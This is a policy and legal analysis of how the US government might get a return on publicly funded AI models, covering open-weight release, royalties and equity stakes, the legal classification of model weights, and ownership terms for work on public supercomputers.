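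A model with free weights can still be expensive to run. Genesis-Science-1 would need about two terabytes of memory, more than a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has. A small college would have to buy two such servers, at several hundred thousand dollars, or rent access from a company that had them. It would also have to run the model safely. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* warns that open weights "do not eliminate the need for permissions, evaluations, sandboxing, audit logs" and other controls. Publishing the weights helps the public most if some institution also offers the model at a low price.

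### Rivals and attackers

The obvious objection to open weights is that publication gives everyone the same access. Suppose American taxpayers pay $50 million for an open model that designs battery materials. A Chinese battery maker could download it the day it was released, and so could an American rival of the company that trained it. If the model were also good at finding flaws in industrial control software, a criminal group could strip out the safeguards and use it to find them, and nobody could recall the group's copy.

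Supporters of publication reply that the rivals already have good open models, many of them Chinese. According to Dina, Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that the United States is "far ahead in closed source" but "dropped the ball on open source". Arcee adds that laboratories doing sensitive work care which country's laws apply to a model's developer. If strong Chinese weights are already freely available, an American model of similar ability gives attackers little new and gives American institutions a domestic option.

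This reply works for models behind the frontier, as those from public projects have been so far, but not for a publicly funded model that could do something dangerous that no open model can yet do. In that case, a funding agency could test the finished model and publish it only if it adds no serious risk, or wait until others have published something comparable. Arcee describes a release review for Genesis-Science-1 that covers the laboratories' materials. That review is useful, but a model can combine harmless documents into harmful advice, so the agency also needs to test the model itself.

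Developers can still make money from a model after publishing its weights, by hosting it or adapting it for customers, which weakens the commercial part of the objection. Investors valued Arcee, which publishes its weights, at more than $1 billion in September 2026. But a developer that expected to recover its costs by selling exclusive access would probably refuse public money that required publication, so such a rule would attract only some developers.

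Arcee's valuation also supports the argument for a financial share. If Genesis-Science-1 succeeds, the public will get the weights, but the increase in the company's value will go to its shareholders, including Vista Equity Partners and Microsoft's venture fund, even though the laboratories' data and expertise will have helped produce it.

### A share of the income

A financial return would benefit taxpayers who never use the model. The government also would not need to receive, store or understand the weights.

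Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has pushed hardest for a financial share. In September 2025 he proposed that the government take half of the patent profits from a few universities first, then draw up a "master deal" for the rest. Soon afterwards, Zhang reports, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, invited research proposals on terms that may require winners to pay the department royalties or share revenue with it in other ways.

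Lutnick's proposal could bring in much less from an AI project than NIST's approach, because it applies to university patent income and most of the money in AI comes from selling access to models. If a university licensed a patent to a start-up for $200,000 a year and the start-up earned $100 million from the resulting model, the government would get at most $100,000 under Lutnick's proposal. A 1% share of the start-up's revenue under NIST's approach would bring in $1 million.

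One difficulty with a revenue share is deciding which revenue to count. Suppose NIST pays for a method that makes training 10% cheaper, and a company uses it in a general chatbot along with a hundred other methods. A royalty on all the chatbot's sales would be far too much, but no accountant could work out how much of those sales was due to the method. The parties would do better to agree in advance on a simple formula that caps the total payment.

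The Commerce Department already had such a formula for chip factories. Its 2023 funding terms required companies that received more than $150 million to share part of any returns that exceeded their own projections by an agreed margin. The government's share was capped at 75% of the award, so a company with a $200 million grant would pay back at most $150 million. Because of the cap, investors know the most a company could owe, but companies also have a reason to submit optimistic forecasts to avoid paying.

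Half of American universities' licensing income would cover roughly a thousandth of the cost of Social Security, although Lutnick claimed that with a half share "our social security system will be paid for". The universities together earn a few billion dollars a year from licensing, while Social Security costs about $1.6 trillion.

Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a related objection. He estimates, according to Zhang, that the federal government gets 20 times more in taxes from university research parks than it would from half of universities' royalties. Ezell is right that the royalties are small. But the comparison includes all the tax from those parks, and some of their tenants would have paid tax elsewhere without them. The comparison is a reason against a royalty only if the royalty would drive away enough business to reduce tax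 revenue.

The Bayh-Dole Coalition thinks that giving the government a share of profits would deter licensing. It says lawmakers considered profit-sharing in early versions of the Bayh-Dole Act and dropped it after federal agencies reached the same conclusion. The agencies were making a prediction about patents, before anyone had tried profit-sharing on the scale of the later system. A university that keeps half of its royalties might still license its inventions, but it would have less reason to pay for the staff who find licensees. For AI start-ups, a small capped royalty would probably deter few investors, while a permanent share of all revenue could easily deter many.

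### From grants to shares

Shares let the holder benefit from a developer's later models as well as its current one, which a licence or a royalty on one product does not. This matters because a model loses most of its value within a few years.

Suppose the state lends a start-up $10 million of computing time in return for 2% of the company. If the company later sells new shares in two rounds, each worth a fifth of the enlarged company, the state's stake shrinks to about 1.3%. At a valuation of $1 billion, that stake would be worth $12.8 million, a modest gain on the original loan. Most start-ups never reach that valuation, so the state would need a few very large successes to make a profit overall. A venture investor faces the same problem but can choose companies purely for profit, whereas a science agency is supposed to fund research that the market neglects. This partly supports Allen's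 objection to running federal research as a venture fund.

The Trump administration has nevertheless turned grants into shares several times. In August 2025 the government took about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. It also dropped the profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of earlier grants. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies for quantum computing, again in return for shares. GlobalFoundries reportedly planned to hand over about 1% of its stock.

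NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in June 2026 that Intel's share price had risen fourfold since the government bought its stake, which would be worth about $35 billion on paper. But the government has invested in at least ten companies, and others may lose money, so one success does not show that the policy makes money overall.

The deal also set a worrying precedent for grant recipients, because the government changed the terms of Intel's award after granting it but before paying. A university or an AI developer that accepted a federal grant might fear a similar demand once its model became valuable. The quantum awards avoid this problem to the extent that the companies knew about the shares when they agreed to take the money.

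### The talks with AI companies

In 2026 the idea spread to the largest AI developers, most of which get little of their funding from research grants. In an April policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute the returns to American households. NOTUS revealed in early June that senior officials were considering government stakes in AI companies, and President Trump confirmed it the next day. Deutscher reports that he told reporters "pieces could be given to the American public".

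On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. A new public fund would hold the stake, which would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* compares the fund to Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth.

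The sums for each household would be small. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, OpenAI's contribution would provide about $1.7 billion, or roughly $13 for each of some 130 million households. Contributions from other developers or growth in OpenAI's value would raise that figure.

In July, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) described the talks as at an early stage, and no public agreement seems to have followed by early December. NOTUS had already warned that the legal mechanism was unclear. A company can issue shares to whomever it likes, but the government needs legal authority to hold them, and the Constitution does not let officials pay out Treasury money without an appropriation from Congress. A dividend to households would therefore almost certainly need a new law.

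Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to give the public a stake in AI companies. His bill, published in June, would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026), which called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the stake as half of each company. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the idea but conceded that it appeals even to conservatives. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump also favours giving Americans a stake, and prefers it to handing out cash.

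Neither plan is a return on public funding. OpenAI would be making a gift, and Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Under the bill, a company with large enough sales would owe half its stock even if it had never taken a grant, and a developer with $150 million in sales would owe nothing even if it had trained its model on a public supercomputer.

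### Votes, vetoes and income

Shares can come with a right to income, a right to vote, or both. As an Intel shareholder, the US government receives any dividends the company pays, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board in most cases. In the same year, it received a single "golden share" in US Steel that pays nothing but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

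OpenAI's reported idea looks closer to the Intel deal, because a fund modeled on Alaska's exists to pay dividends. A 5% stake also could not outvote the other owners.

Sanders wants the public to have both income and control. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* proposes voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the votes and could block decisions it thought harmful to the public. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat any proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one without support from a private shareholder.

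The bill may not give the government half of each company. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out that companies would have to pay in newly issued shares equal to 50% of their outstanding equity. A company with 100 shares would issue another 50, leaving the government with 50 of 150, or one third. It would have to issue 100 to give the government half. With a third of the votes, the commission could not block an ordinary majority decision and would depend on its board seats for influence.

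A government that owned a third of OpenAI would still have to negotiate separately for a copy of the weights, though its large stake would make one easier to get.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it holds back the company's products. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI, whose proposal for a government stake became public days after Washington delayed the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Non-voting shares have the same problem, because their value also falls if a regulator stops a profitable release.

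Supporters can reply that the sums are too small to matter. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 1%, a 5% stake would lose about $430 million, trivial in a federal budget of around $7 trillion. The government also already has a larger interest in company profits through its 21% tax, and it still regulates banks and drug makers.

The tax comparison answers part of the objection well. But the government taxes every company and so has no reason to favor one, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone could tempt officials to go easier on OpenAI than on Anthropic. Altman's plan for equal contributions would remove most of that temptation among the large developers, but it would still leave smaller competitors at a disadvantage and give officials a reason to be lenient with the large ones as a group. Politicians have also enjoyed advertising the gain on Intel, and a yearly dividend would give voters a reason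 to dislike delays.

An independent fund manager would reduce the conflict of interest, provided that the regulator neither runs the fund nor depends on it for money. Sanders's plan instead gives one commission both the job of slowing AI down when necessary and a fund that would use the same shares to pay for health care, education and housing. Each time the commission blocked a profitable model, it would reduce the money available for those programmes. A capped royalty creates less of a conflict, because the state gains nothing from further sales once it has received the full amount.

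## Are weights an invention, data or software?

Broad and narrow readings of the government's rights differ partly because the standard US clauses were written before anyone had to classify model weights. The clauses refer only to inventions, copyrighted works, data and software, so the government's rights under them depend on which of these categories covers weights. The Department of Energy's Genesis template, by contrast, names weights in its definition of "AI Artifact".

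| If weights are | Clause that applies | What the government gets | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invention | Bayh-Dole Act | Free licence and march-in rights | Bare numbers are probably not patentable |
| A copyrighted work made under a grant | Grant rules, section 200.315 | Federal-purpose licence | Weights may have no human author |
| Data produced under a grant | The same section | Right to obtain and use them | The rule does not define "data" |
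| Software in a defence contract | 252.227-7014 | Rights based on who paid, or the vendor's licence if commercial | Software excludes databases |
| Technical data in a defence contract | 252.227-7013 | Rights based on who paid, with some exceptions in the government's favour | Technical data excludes software |
| None of these | No standard clause | Whatever the contract grants | Weights look technical, whatever the model is for |

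### Patents

US patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and a list of numbers is none of these. The law firm Sidley Austin, writing in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, thinks weights are unlikely to be patentable on their own. It cites *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging*, in which the Federal Circuit rejected a patent claim to data describing how a device handles colour and space in an image.

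A developer has a better chance of patenting its training method than the weights, but the method has to improve the technology itself. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, the Federal Circuit refused to allow patents on using ordinary machine learning to schedule broadcasts and live events. The patent office has since become more receptive to AI patents. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025), it accepted a method for teaching a model new tasks without losing its old ones, and it told examiners not to reject AI claims as a class.

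The NSF-funded chemistry model discussed earlier came with a new training method. Many academic teams instead apply a standard method to a new data set. If the university had done that, it would probably have made no patentable invention, and the Bayh-Dole Act would give the NSF no rights, even if the NSF had paid for the entire project.

If a method may be patentable, the university must disclose it to the NSF, even if it would rather keep it secret, and must explain in enough technical detail how it works. The NSF would then have a written description that could help a contractor train a similar model, but it would not have the weights.

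Methods that an AI system devises by itself may fall outside the Act. Patent law requires a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal*, so a method with no human inventor can't be patented and is hard to call something that "may be patentable". A developer whose AI agents do much of its research could argue that some of its best funded methods are not subject inventions. It would have to give up patenting them, but a company that prefers secrecy might accept that.

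### Copyright

Copyright also requires a human author. The Copyright Office's manual already contained this rule in 1973, according to the casebook *Copyright* (Picker, 2025). In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. The Supreme Court declined to revisit the rule in 2026, as Ham notes in *Can AI-Generated Works Be Copyrighted?*

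The same reasoning extends fairly easily to weights, although that case was about a picture and the second part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* is about what AI systems produce. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. No engineer picks the final numbers or could predict them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compare weights with AI outputs and conclude that they lack a human author. Sidley Austin also thinks copyright in weights is unlikely.

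The best argument for copyright in weights is that people choose the training data, the architecture and the settings. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices are enough to make someone the author of the weights. They probably aren't, because developers make most of them to improve performance, and copyright does not protect purely functional choices. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Copyright Office also thinks most text prompts give users too little control to make them authors of the output. An engineer who adds chemistry papers to the training data has even less control over any one weight than someone typing a prompt has over a picture.

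If weights have no copyright, they fall outside both the NSF's federal-purpose licence and its power to make the university put copyrighted works in a public repository. But nobody would need a copyright licence to copy them. If the NSF already had the chemistry model's weights, copyright law would not stop it from running them or even giving them to a rival company. To get weights that were still on the start-up's servers, the NSF would have to rely on its separate right to obtain data produced under the award.

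*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* also considers whether weights are a compressed copy of the training text. If they are, publishers and writers may hold copyrights in them that the university can't license to the NSF. If a court accepted the compression argument, a defence contractor could also breach its contract by delivering the weights that the Navy had ordered. Under *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software*, a contractor needs written approval to include someone else's copyrighted software in a delivery unless it has obtained the necessary licences, and the technical-data clause has a similar rule for data.

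The European Union also grants a right over some databases because of the investment that went into them, even if making them took no creativity. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* suggests that this right might cover weights but that copyright probably doesn't. The United States has no equivalent database right.

### Trade secrets

In practice, American developers protect unpublished weights as trade secrets. Under federal law, the information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as encrypting the files and limiting who can open them. The protection can last indefinitely and doesn't require registration, but registering a copyright requires a deposit that is at least partly public, according to a guide on Mondaq.

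Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not stop a competitor from developing the same thing independently or working it out from the product. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's open Llama weights on answers from OpenAI's closed system. The researchers got similar behaviour without seeing OpenAI's weights.

Weights can remain secret after they are given to the government. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets from disclosure, and federal officials can face criminal penalties for disclosing them without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a trade secret confidential and then discloses it.

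The greater danger is a licence that allows disclosure. If the Navy has unlimited rights in a company's weights, it can publish them, and the company can't complain that officials broke a promise. The Navy may also be free to publish the weights if the drive they came on lacks a restrictive legend.

A company may still warn outsiders that the material belongs to it. Boeing delivered data to the Air Force with a notice that non-government readers needed permission from Boeing or the government to use it. The Air Force rejected the notice because the contract allowed only certain markings. According to LexBlog's *Technically Still Yours* (2020), the Federal Circuit agreed with Boeing that the marking rules apply only to notices that restrict the government's own rights. A similar notice on weights could deter a rival that obtained a copy improperly, but it would not bind a rival that the government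 had authorised to use them.

If the company publishes the weights, it loses the trade secret and may also widen the government's licence. The defence clauses give the government unlimited rights in non-commercial software and data that are publicly available, even if private money paid for them.

### The case for software

The defence definition of a computer program is a set of "instructions, rules, or routines" that can cause a computer to perform a specific operation. Weights arguably do this. A Navy computer that diagnoses engine faults with one set of weights could write poetry with another set of the same architecture, without any change to the code that runs the model.

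The definition of software also includes formulae and related material that would let someone recreate the software. Henderson and Lemley note that someone with the weights can usually rewrite the program that runs them, but nobody can recover the weights from that program. The Wolters Kluwer article calls each weight "a simple instruction", although it is about European copyright.

### The case for technical data

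A file of weights can't run by itself. A separate program has to load the numbers and multiply them by the user's input. The defence clauses define a database as recorded data that a computer can process, which describes a weights file well.

They also exclude databases from software. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) says a database can instead be technical data, like an engineering drawing. Technical data means recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature", and the weights of a model that diagnoses engines would easily qualify.

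The definitions are circular because software and databases each exclude the other, so a lawyer has to know which one the weights are before applying either exclusion. The argument for software is probably stronger, because people run weights to get a result rather than looking up individual values as they would in a database. But the text also allows a reasonable argument that weights are a database.

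### What the Navy would gain or lose

Whether the weights count as data or software makes little difference to the basic licence for a jointly funded model. If the Navy and the company shared the cost of a non-commercial engine model, the Navy would normally get government-purpose rights either way.

The label matters more for the $500 million general-purpose model that the company built with private money. Suppose the company has never offered that model for sale but agrees to deliver it. If the weights are software, the Navy gets restricted rights and may run them on one computer at a time unless the contract allows more. If they are technical data, the Navy gets limited rights, which let it use them throughout the government on any number of machines. But limited rights, unlike restricted rights, don't normally let a service contractor fix or adapt the model for the Navy.

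The Navy could gain much more under a provision in *Rights in Technical Data* that grants unlimited rights in technical data "necessary for installation, operation, maintenance, or training purposes" (meaning the training of people), regardless of who paid for the data. A model can't operate without its weights, so the Navy could claim the right to publish a $500 million model it had not helped to fund.

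The company would have a good argument that the provision makes sense for manuals, which tell people how to operate a product, but not for weights, which are part of the product. The provision also excludes detailed manufacturing or process data, and the company could try to fit the weights into that exception. Still, Evans and Conroy warn that the Defense Department has taken an extremely broad view of a similar provision for commercial products, and could try to use that provision to override commercial licences for data sets. They don't think the same approach would work for software.

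Commercial developers have a second reason to prefer the software label, because the Navy would then normally have to accept the vendor's licence. If a developer calls its weights "data" in a proposal, the government's lawyers may cite that wording to argue that the weights are not software.

### Fine-tuning under a contract

Classifying weights as software is riskier for developers if they retrain a model under a defence contract. When a company modifies a privately funded program under such a contract, the government often gets government-purpose rights in the modified part. The company generally has to prove which parts were privately funded. Evans and Conroy, who assume that a model's learned parameters are part of its code, doubt that a company could prove this for a neural network whose workings nobody can explain.

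They overstate the difficulty of tracing the changes. An engineer who has kept the original weights can subtract them from the new ones to see exactly which numbers changed. Full fine-tuning poses a harder problem because it may change nearly every number by a tiny amount, and the subtraction does not show whether the result is one modified program or billions of separable private parts. Training an adapter avoids most of this problem because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

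Civilian contracts may be harsher on developers. Their general clause uses "data" to cover both technical data and software, so it probably covers weights under either label. Evans and Conroy argue that even a slight change to delivered software during the contract, such as updated parameters, could give the government unlimited rights. A company would reply that the clause protects minor modifications of its private software, as in the medical-model example earlier. Evans and Conroy suggest that contractors consider avoiding this dispute by offering only static models, which do not learn during the work. That protects the developer, but the agency may get a less useful model.

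### Weights that fit no category

Defence clauses do not cover everything a contractor records. In *Raytheon Company v. USA* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims held that a company's lists of its vendors were not technical data. The government can't claim a licence in proprietary information of this kind, as Blank Rome's *Court of Federal Claims Confirms “Technical Data” Grants No General Right of Access* explains. The course *Demystifying IP/Data Rights in Government Contracts* (Nash and Felder, 2024) raised the general question of what happens to information that fits none of the definitions.

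Suppose the Navy pays a company for a model that predicts the price of spare parts, and the company trains it on invoices. The definition of technical data excludes financial and pricing information, so it probably excludes the invoices. The company could argue that the weights are excluded too, since they come entirely from the invoices. That argument would probably fail, because the weights determine how a computer makes a prediction, which is technical whatever the model predicts. The Navy could therefore end up with a licence to the weights but not to the invoices it would need to retrain the model.

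### What agencies have tried

In *Acquiring Machine-Readable Data* (2022), the Air Force lawyers Bowne and Holte wrote that the defence rules do not provide rights to data sets and that officials should consider negotiating for them. They also thought the government should get unlimited or government-purpose rights in a model trained on its own data. But their sample clauses don't mention weights. The clauses define data as recorded information in any form, which probably includes weights, but explicitly give the government ownership only of what the model produces. An official who copied them unchanged might still have to argue about rights in the model itself.

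GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gave the government ownership of "Custom Developments", including changes to a model from training or fine-tuning done specifically for the government. The contractor kept the base model. Under this wording, an agency would own its fine-tuned weights without having to prove that they were data or software.

However, owning the weights would not guarantee that the government had a copy. The draft required the contractor to delete all custom developments from its systems at the end of the contract unless the government directed otherwise. It also required open formats, but its detailed export rule covered government data and content, not model weights. If an agency forgot to ask for its fine-tuned model, the contractor could therefore delete the only copy. And if copyright does not protect weights, "ownership"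 would consist mostly of the contractor's promises, which would be hard to enforce against a stranger who obtained a copy.

GSA published a revised draft that June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), it still required contractors to assign custom developments to the government but added protection for their existing material. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), written for companies that sell to the government, objected that this protection left out private material developed after the contract began. Existing procurement rules protect such material. The omission could matter to an AI developer that releases a new base model every few months, so GSA should correct it. GSA issued the June text only as a proposal, to collect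 comments before deciding on any further action.

### What would settle the question

No court or contract appeals board appears to have decided by December 2026 whether weights are software or technical data. Sidley Austin found no US decision by mid-2026 that directly established copyright in them. DoD could have settled whether weights are software or technical data when it rewrote its procurement rules in February 2026. It kept the exclusions for databases and software, and its opening definitions don't mention weights or what counts as a database.

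A board could decide the point if the Navy challenged a company's restrictions on a set of weights and the company appealed. The decision would guide other defence contracts, but it might take years, and both sides would have good reasons to settle first. It would not decide whether weights are data under a grant or are protected by copyright.

A definition in the procurement rules would be quicker and clearer. DoD could call weights software, but it would then have to replace the one-computer limit with one suited to large models. If it called them technical data, it would need to say that the provision on operating manuals does not give away privately funded weights. A separate category would be better than either, because DoD could base the licence on who paid for the training and state how many machines the government may use.

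Until then, the parties can name the weights in the contract. The Navy's agreement could list the original model, the fine-tuned version and any adapter as separate files, each with a licence that applies whether a court later calls them software or technical data. The label would still matter somewhat, because the defence clauses for non-commercial material don't let the parties agree to less than restricted rights in software or limited rights in technical data. A careful contracting officer would make sure each licence met both minimums.

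## Does public computing time count as public funding?

Classifying a model's weights as data or software helps the government only if one of its funding clauses applies. A company that trains a model on a public supercomputer may never receive any money, but it does receive computing time it would otherwise have to pay for. At two dollars an hour, renting an AI chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) for a million hours would cost $2 million.

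US law mostly treats free computing time as help rather than funding, so the developer's obligations depend on the user agreement it signs with the facility. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories run the country's fastest public computers, uses several such agreements. Some give the government unlimited rights in the results, while others give it almost none.

### The definition of a funding agreement

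The Bayh-Dole Act applies only to work under a funding agreement, which the U.S. Code limits to contracts, grants and cooperative agreements for research that the government funds "in whole or in part". On a broad reading, the government partly funds any research that uses a public supercomputer, because it pays for the machine's chips, electricity and staff.

That argument fails for most public machines under the Act's regulations. Under the eCFR's *§ 401.1 Scope*, letting someone use "government-owned research facilities", with the usual technical help, does not create a funding agreement, whether or not the user pays. Officials who proposed this exclusion in the Federal Register (1985) reasoned that the government assists such work without directly funding it, and that facility users should normally keep title to their inventions.

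The officials added that the Act would apply if a grant or contract also funded the research. The government therefore still gets its licence when a university team runs an NSF-funded project on an Energy Department machine, even if the computer time was free.

The exclusion covers only facilities that the government owns. Many academic supercomputers belong to universities that bought them with NSF grants, and at least one of the newest machines at a national laboratory is leased. Users of these machines would have to rely on the wording of the Act. They would probably still win, because permission to run a program is not an agreement to perform research for an agency. The regulation's closest example helps them less, because it describes an instrument bought with federal money and later used for an invention whose expenses were all private. If the NSF still pays for a supercomputer's electricity,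 some of the expenses are public.

### The Energy Department's older claim to title

Two laws older than the Bayh-Dole Act also matter at Energy Department laboratories. The Atomic Energy Act and a 1974 law on non-nuclear energy research give the department title to inventions made under almost any arrangement with it that includes research. The relevant part of the Atomic Energy Act applies even if the department spends nothing. A company that receives free computer time could therefore lose ownership of a new training method by default, a harsher result than a university with a grant would face.

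In practice, the department gives up most of this claim in advance through "class waivers", which set the terms for whole groups of users. Its lawyers concluded that no statute or regulation requires it to keep a free, non-commercial licence when users pay the full cost, and it has dropped that licence for some industrial users who pay less. The *User Agreement General Comments FAQ* (2023) from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, is therefore wrong to tell users that the department must always keep one.

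### What each user agreement requires

The table shows the main US terms. NAIRR is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme led by the NSF.

| Type of use | What the user pays for the machine | Who owns the results | What the user must publish | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, open research | Nothing | User may take title to its inventions | Results, in the open literature | Free patent licence, march-in rights and unlimited rights in data |
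| Energy Department, proprietary research | Full cost | User | A report without confidential details | No general licence |
| Energy Department, industrial users of leadership computing | Less than full cost | User | An agreed list of results and data | No licence |
| NAIRR | Usually nothing | Depends on the host and on any grant | Depends on the host and on any grant | Depends on the host and on any grant |

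The open-research terms come from the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*, which covers users who neither pay to use the machine nor receive cash. These users must intend to publish, and their work must not be aimed at a specific commercial product. If a user doesn't want title to an invention, the contractor that runs the laboratory may claim it.

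The data terms matter more for weights. The government, the laboratory and the user all get unlimited rights in technical data "first produced or specifically used" in the work. If weights count as technical data, the government could publish a model trained under these terms or give it to a competitor.

The phrase "specifically used" creates a risk for any company that brings a private model to the machine. Fine-tuning the model there requires loading its weights, and the government could argue that the company had therefore "specifically used" them in the project. Under that reading, a few weeks of free computing could give the government unlimited rights in a model that cost the company $100 million. The company could argue that its weights are software and not technical data, but getting a written exception before copying anything to the laboratory's disks would be much safer.

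These rights are of limited use to the government if it doesn't receive the data. The user must hand over data only if the statement of work lists them, if staff need them for their own part of the work, or if safety requires it. If a company deleted its files at the end of the project, the government might have unlimited rights in weights that the company no longer had.

### Paying for secrecy

A separate waiver, the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver of the Government's Domestic and Foreign Patent Rights*, covers users who pay the full cost and do not collaborate with laboratory scientists. These users own their inventions, and the government gets neither a general licence nor march-in rights. They may normally mark all their data as proprietary, but they must report inventions, provide a non-confidential account of the work and license anything they build into the facility.

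Paying full price for time on a public computer is close to renting a commercial cloud server, and it seems fair that the customer should keep the product. But one of the department's reasons for the waiver fits AI badly. It wrote that proprietary users do not generally make new inventions at its facilities, but test a material or confirm research they have already done elsewhere. A company that trains a model is doing something different, because the weights do not exist until the machine computes them.

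A computing facility can also require paying users to make some information public. The 2016 *Proprietary User Agreement* for NERSC, Berkeley Lab's computing centre, required them to agree on a "meaningful list" of results and data for public release, and treated the project's title and scope as public. According to *Using National User Facilities*, Berkeley Lab still offers both open and proprietary agreements.

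### Leadership computing

Companies can get the best terms through the department's leadership-computing programmes, which award large blocks of time on its fastest machines. INCITE is for projects that address "grand challenges" in science and engineering. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) distributes up to 30% of the time on the department's main science supercomputers, favouring high-risk simulations related to the department's mission. Oak Ridge's director can also award discretionary time.

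Under all three, industrial users can do confidential work without paying the full cost, according to the Department of Energy's *Class Waiver for U.S. Industrial Users*. They own their inventions and data. The government gets no licence, no march-in rights and no commitment to manufacture in the United States. The company and the laboratory need only agree on a meaningful list of results and data to publish. A company could therefore train a model at public expense, publish some test scores and keep the weights secret.

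The department offered such generous terms partly because Congress wanted more companies to use the machines, and many ALCC applicants were small or medium-sized businesses that could not afford the full price. The programme was also modest in scale by the standards of AI training. In 2014 it made 43 awards totalling just over three billion processor-hours, on much slower hardware than today's. A reviewer would probably reject a proposal to train a general chatbot, since projects must serve the programme's scientific aims. The terms are harder to justify for a commercially valuable scientific model, because the government gives the company free computing and gets fewer rights than it would from an academic group doing open research.

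The ALCC waiver applies only if no federal money funds any part of the project, directly or through another recipient, apart from the contract that runs the facility. Even a $50,000 federal grant to the company for the same work would rule it out. Foreign-controlled companies can qualify if officials find that their participation would benefit the programme and the United States.

### The National AI Research Resource

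The NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 to give researchers AI computing they could not otherwise afford. The pilot combines time on public machines with cloud computing and other resources from companies, so the terms a user must accept depend largely on where the work runs. A team that received time at an Energy Department facility would sign that facility's agreement, while a team with donated cloud credits would accept the cloud company's terms.

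A NAIRR allocation on its own probably gives the government no Bayh-Dole licence. But many academic users also have a federal grant for the same research, and the grant gives the government both the licence and the right to data. Two teams could train identical models on the same machine, one with a grant and one with a private donation, and the government might have rights only in the grant-funded model.

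### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

The Energy Department's newest AI machines mix public and private use in a single system. Oak Ridge is leasing the Lux supercomputer from its partners rather than buying it, according to the laboratory's computing director, Gina Tourassi, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Oak Ridge operates the machine and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux was running by 20 November 2026.

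AMD is investing in the machine alongside the department, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. A department official said the companies would supply the hardware and capital and both sides would share the computing power, TribLive reported.

Public descriptions of Lux omit how the partners divide the time and who owns a model trained on the machine. AMD helped pay for the machine, so it could argue that it owes the government nothing for a model trained in its own share of the time. A team using the Energy Department's share would probably be bound by its award or a user agreement. The lease also puts Lux outside the literal wording of the "government-owned" exclusion, although the government owns the building. The department could remove the doubt by publishing the terms for models trained on Lux.

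Less is settled about the two machines planned for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced Solstice in October 2025 as a 100,000-GPU system built with Nvidia and Oracle. The other machine, Equinox, will have 10,000 GPUs. Nvidia said Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases". The phrase suggests that companies will get some of the computing time but doesn't specify how much. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, could not tell from the announcement who was paying for Solstice or where it would be. Argonne has since said that both machines will be on its campus, but describes them as still in planning.

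The missing terms matter because Solstice is large enough for a company to train a model near the frontier on it, inside a national laboratory. Sixty million GPU-hours would be enough. Solstice could supply that in 25 days using all its GPUs, or in 100 days if the company had a quarter of the machine.

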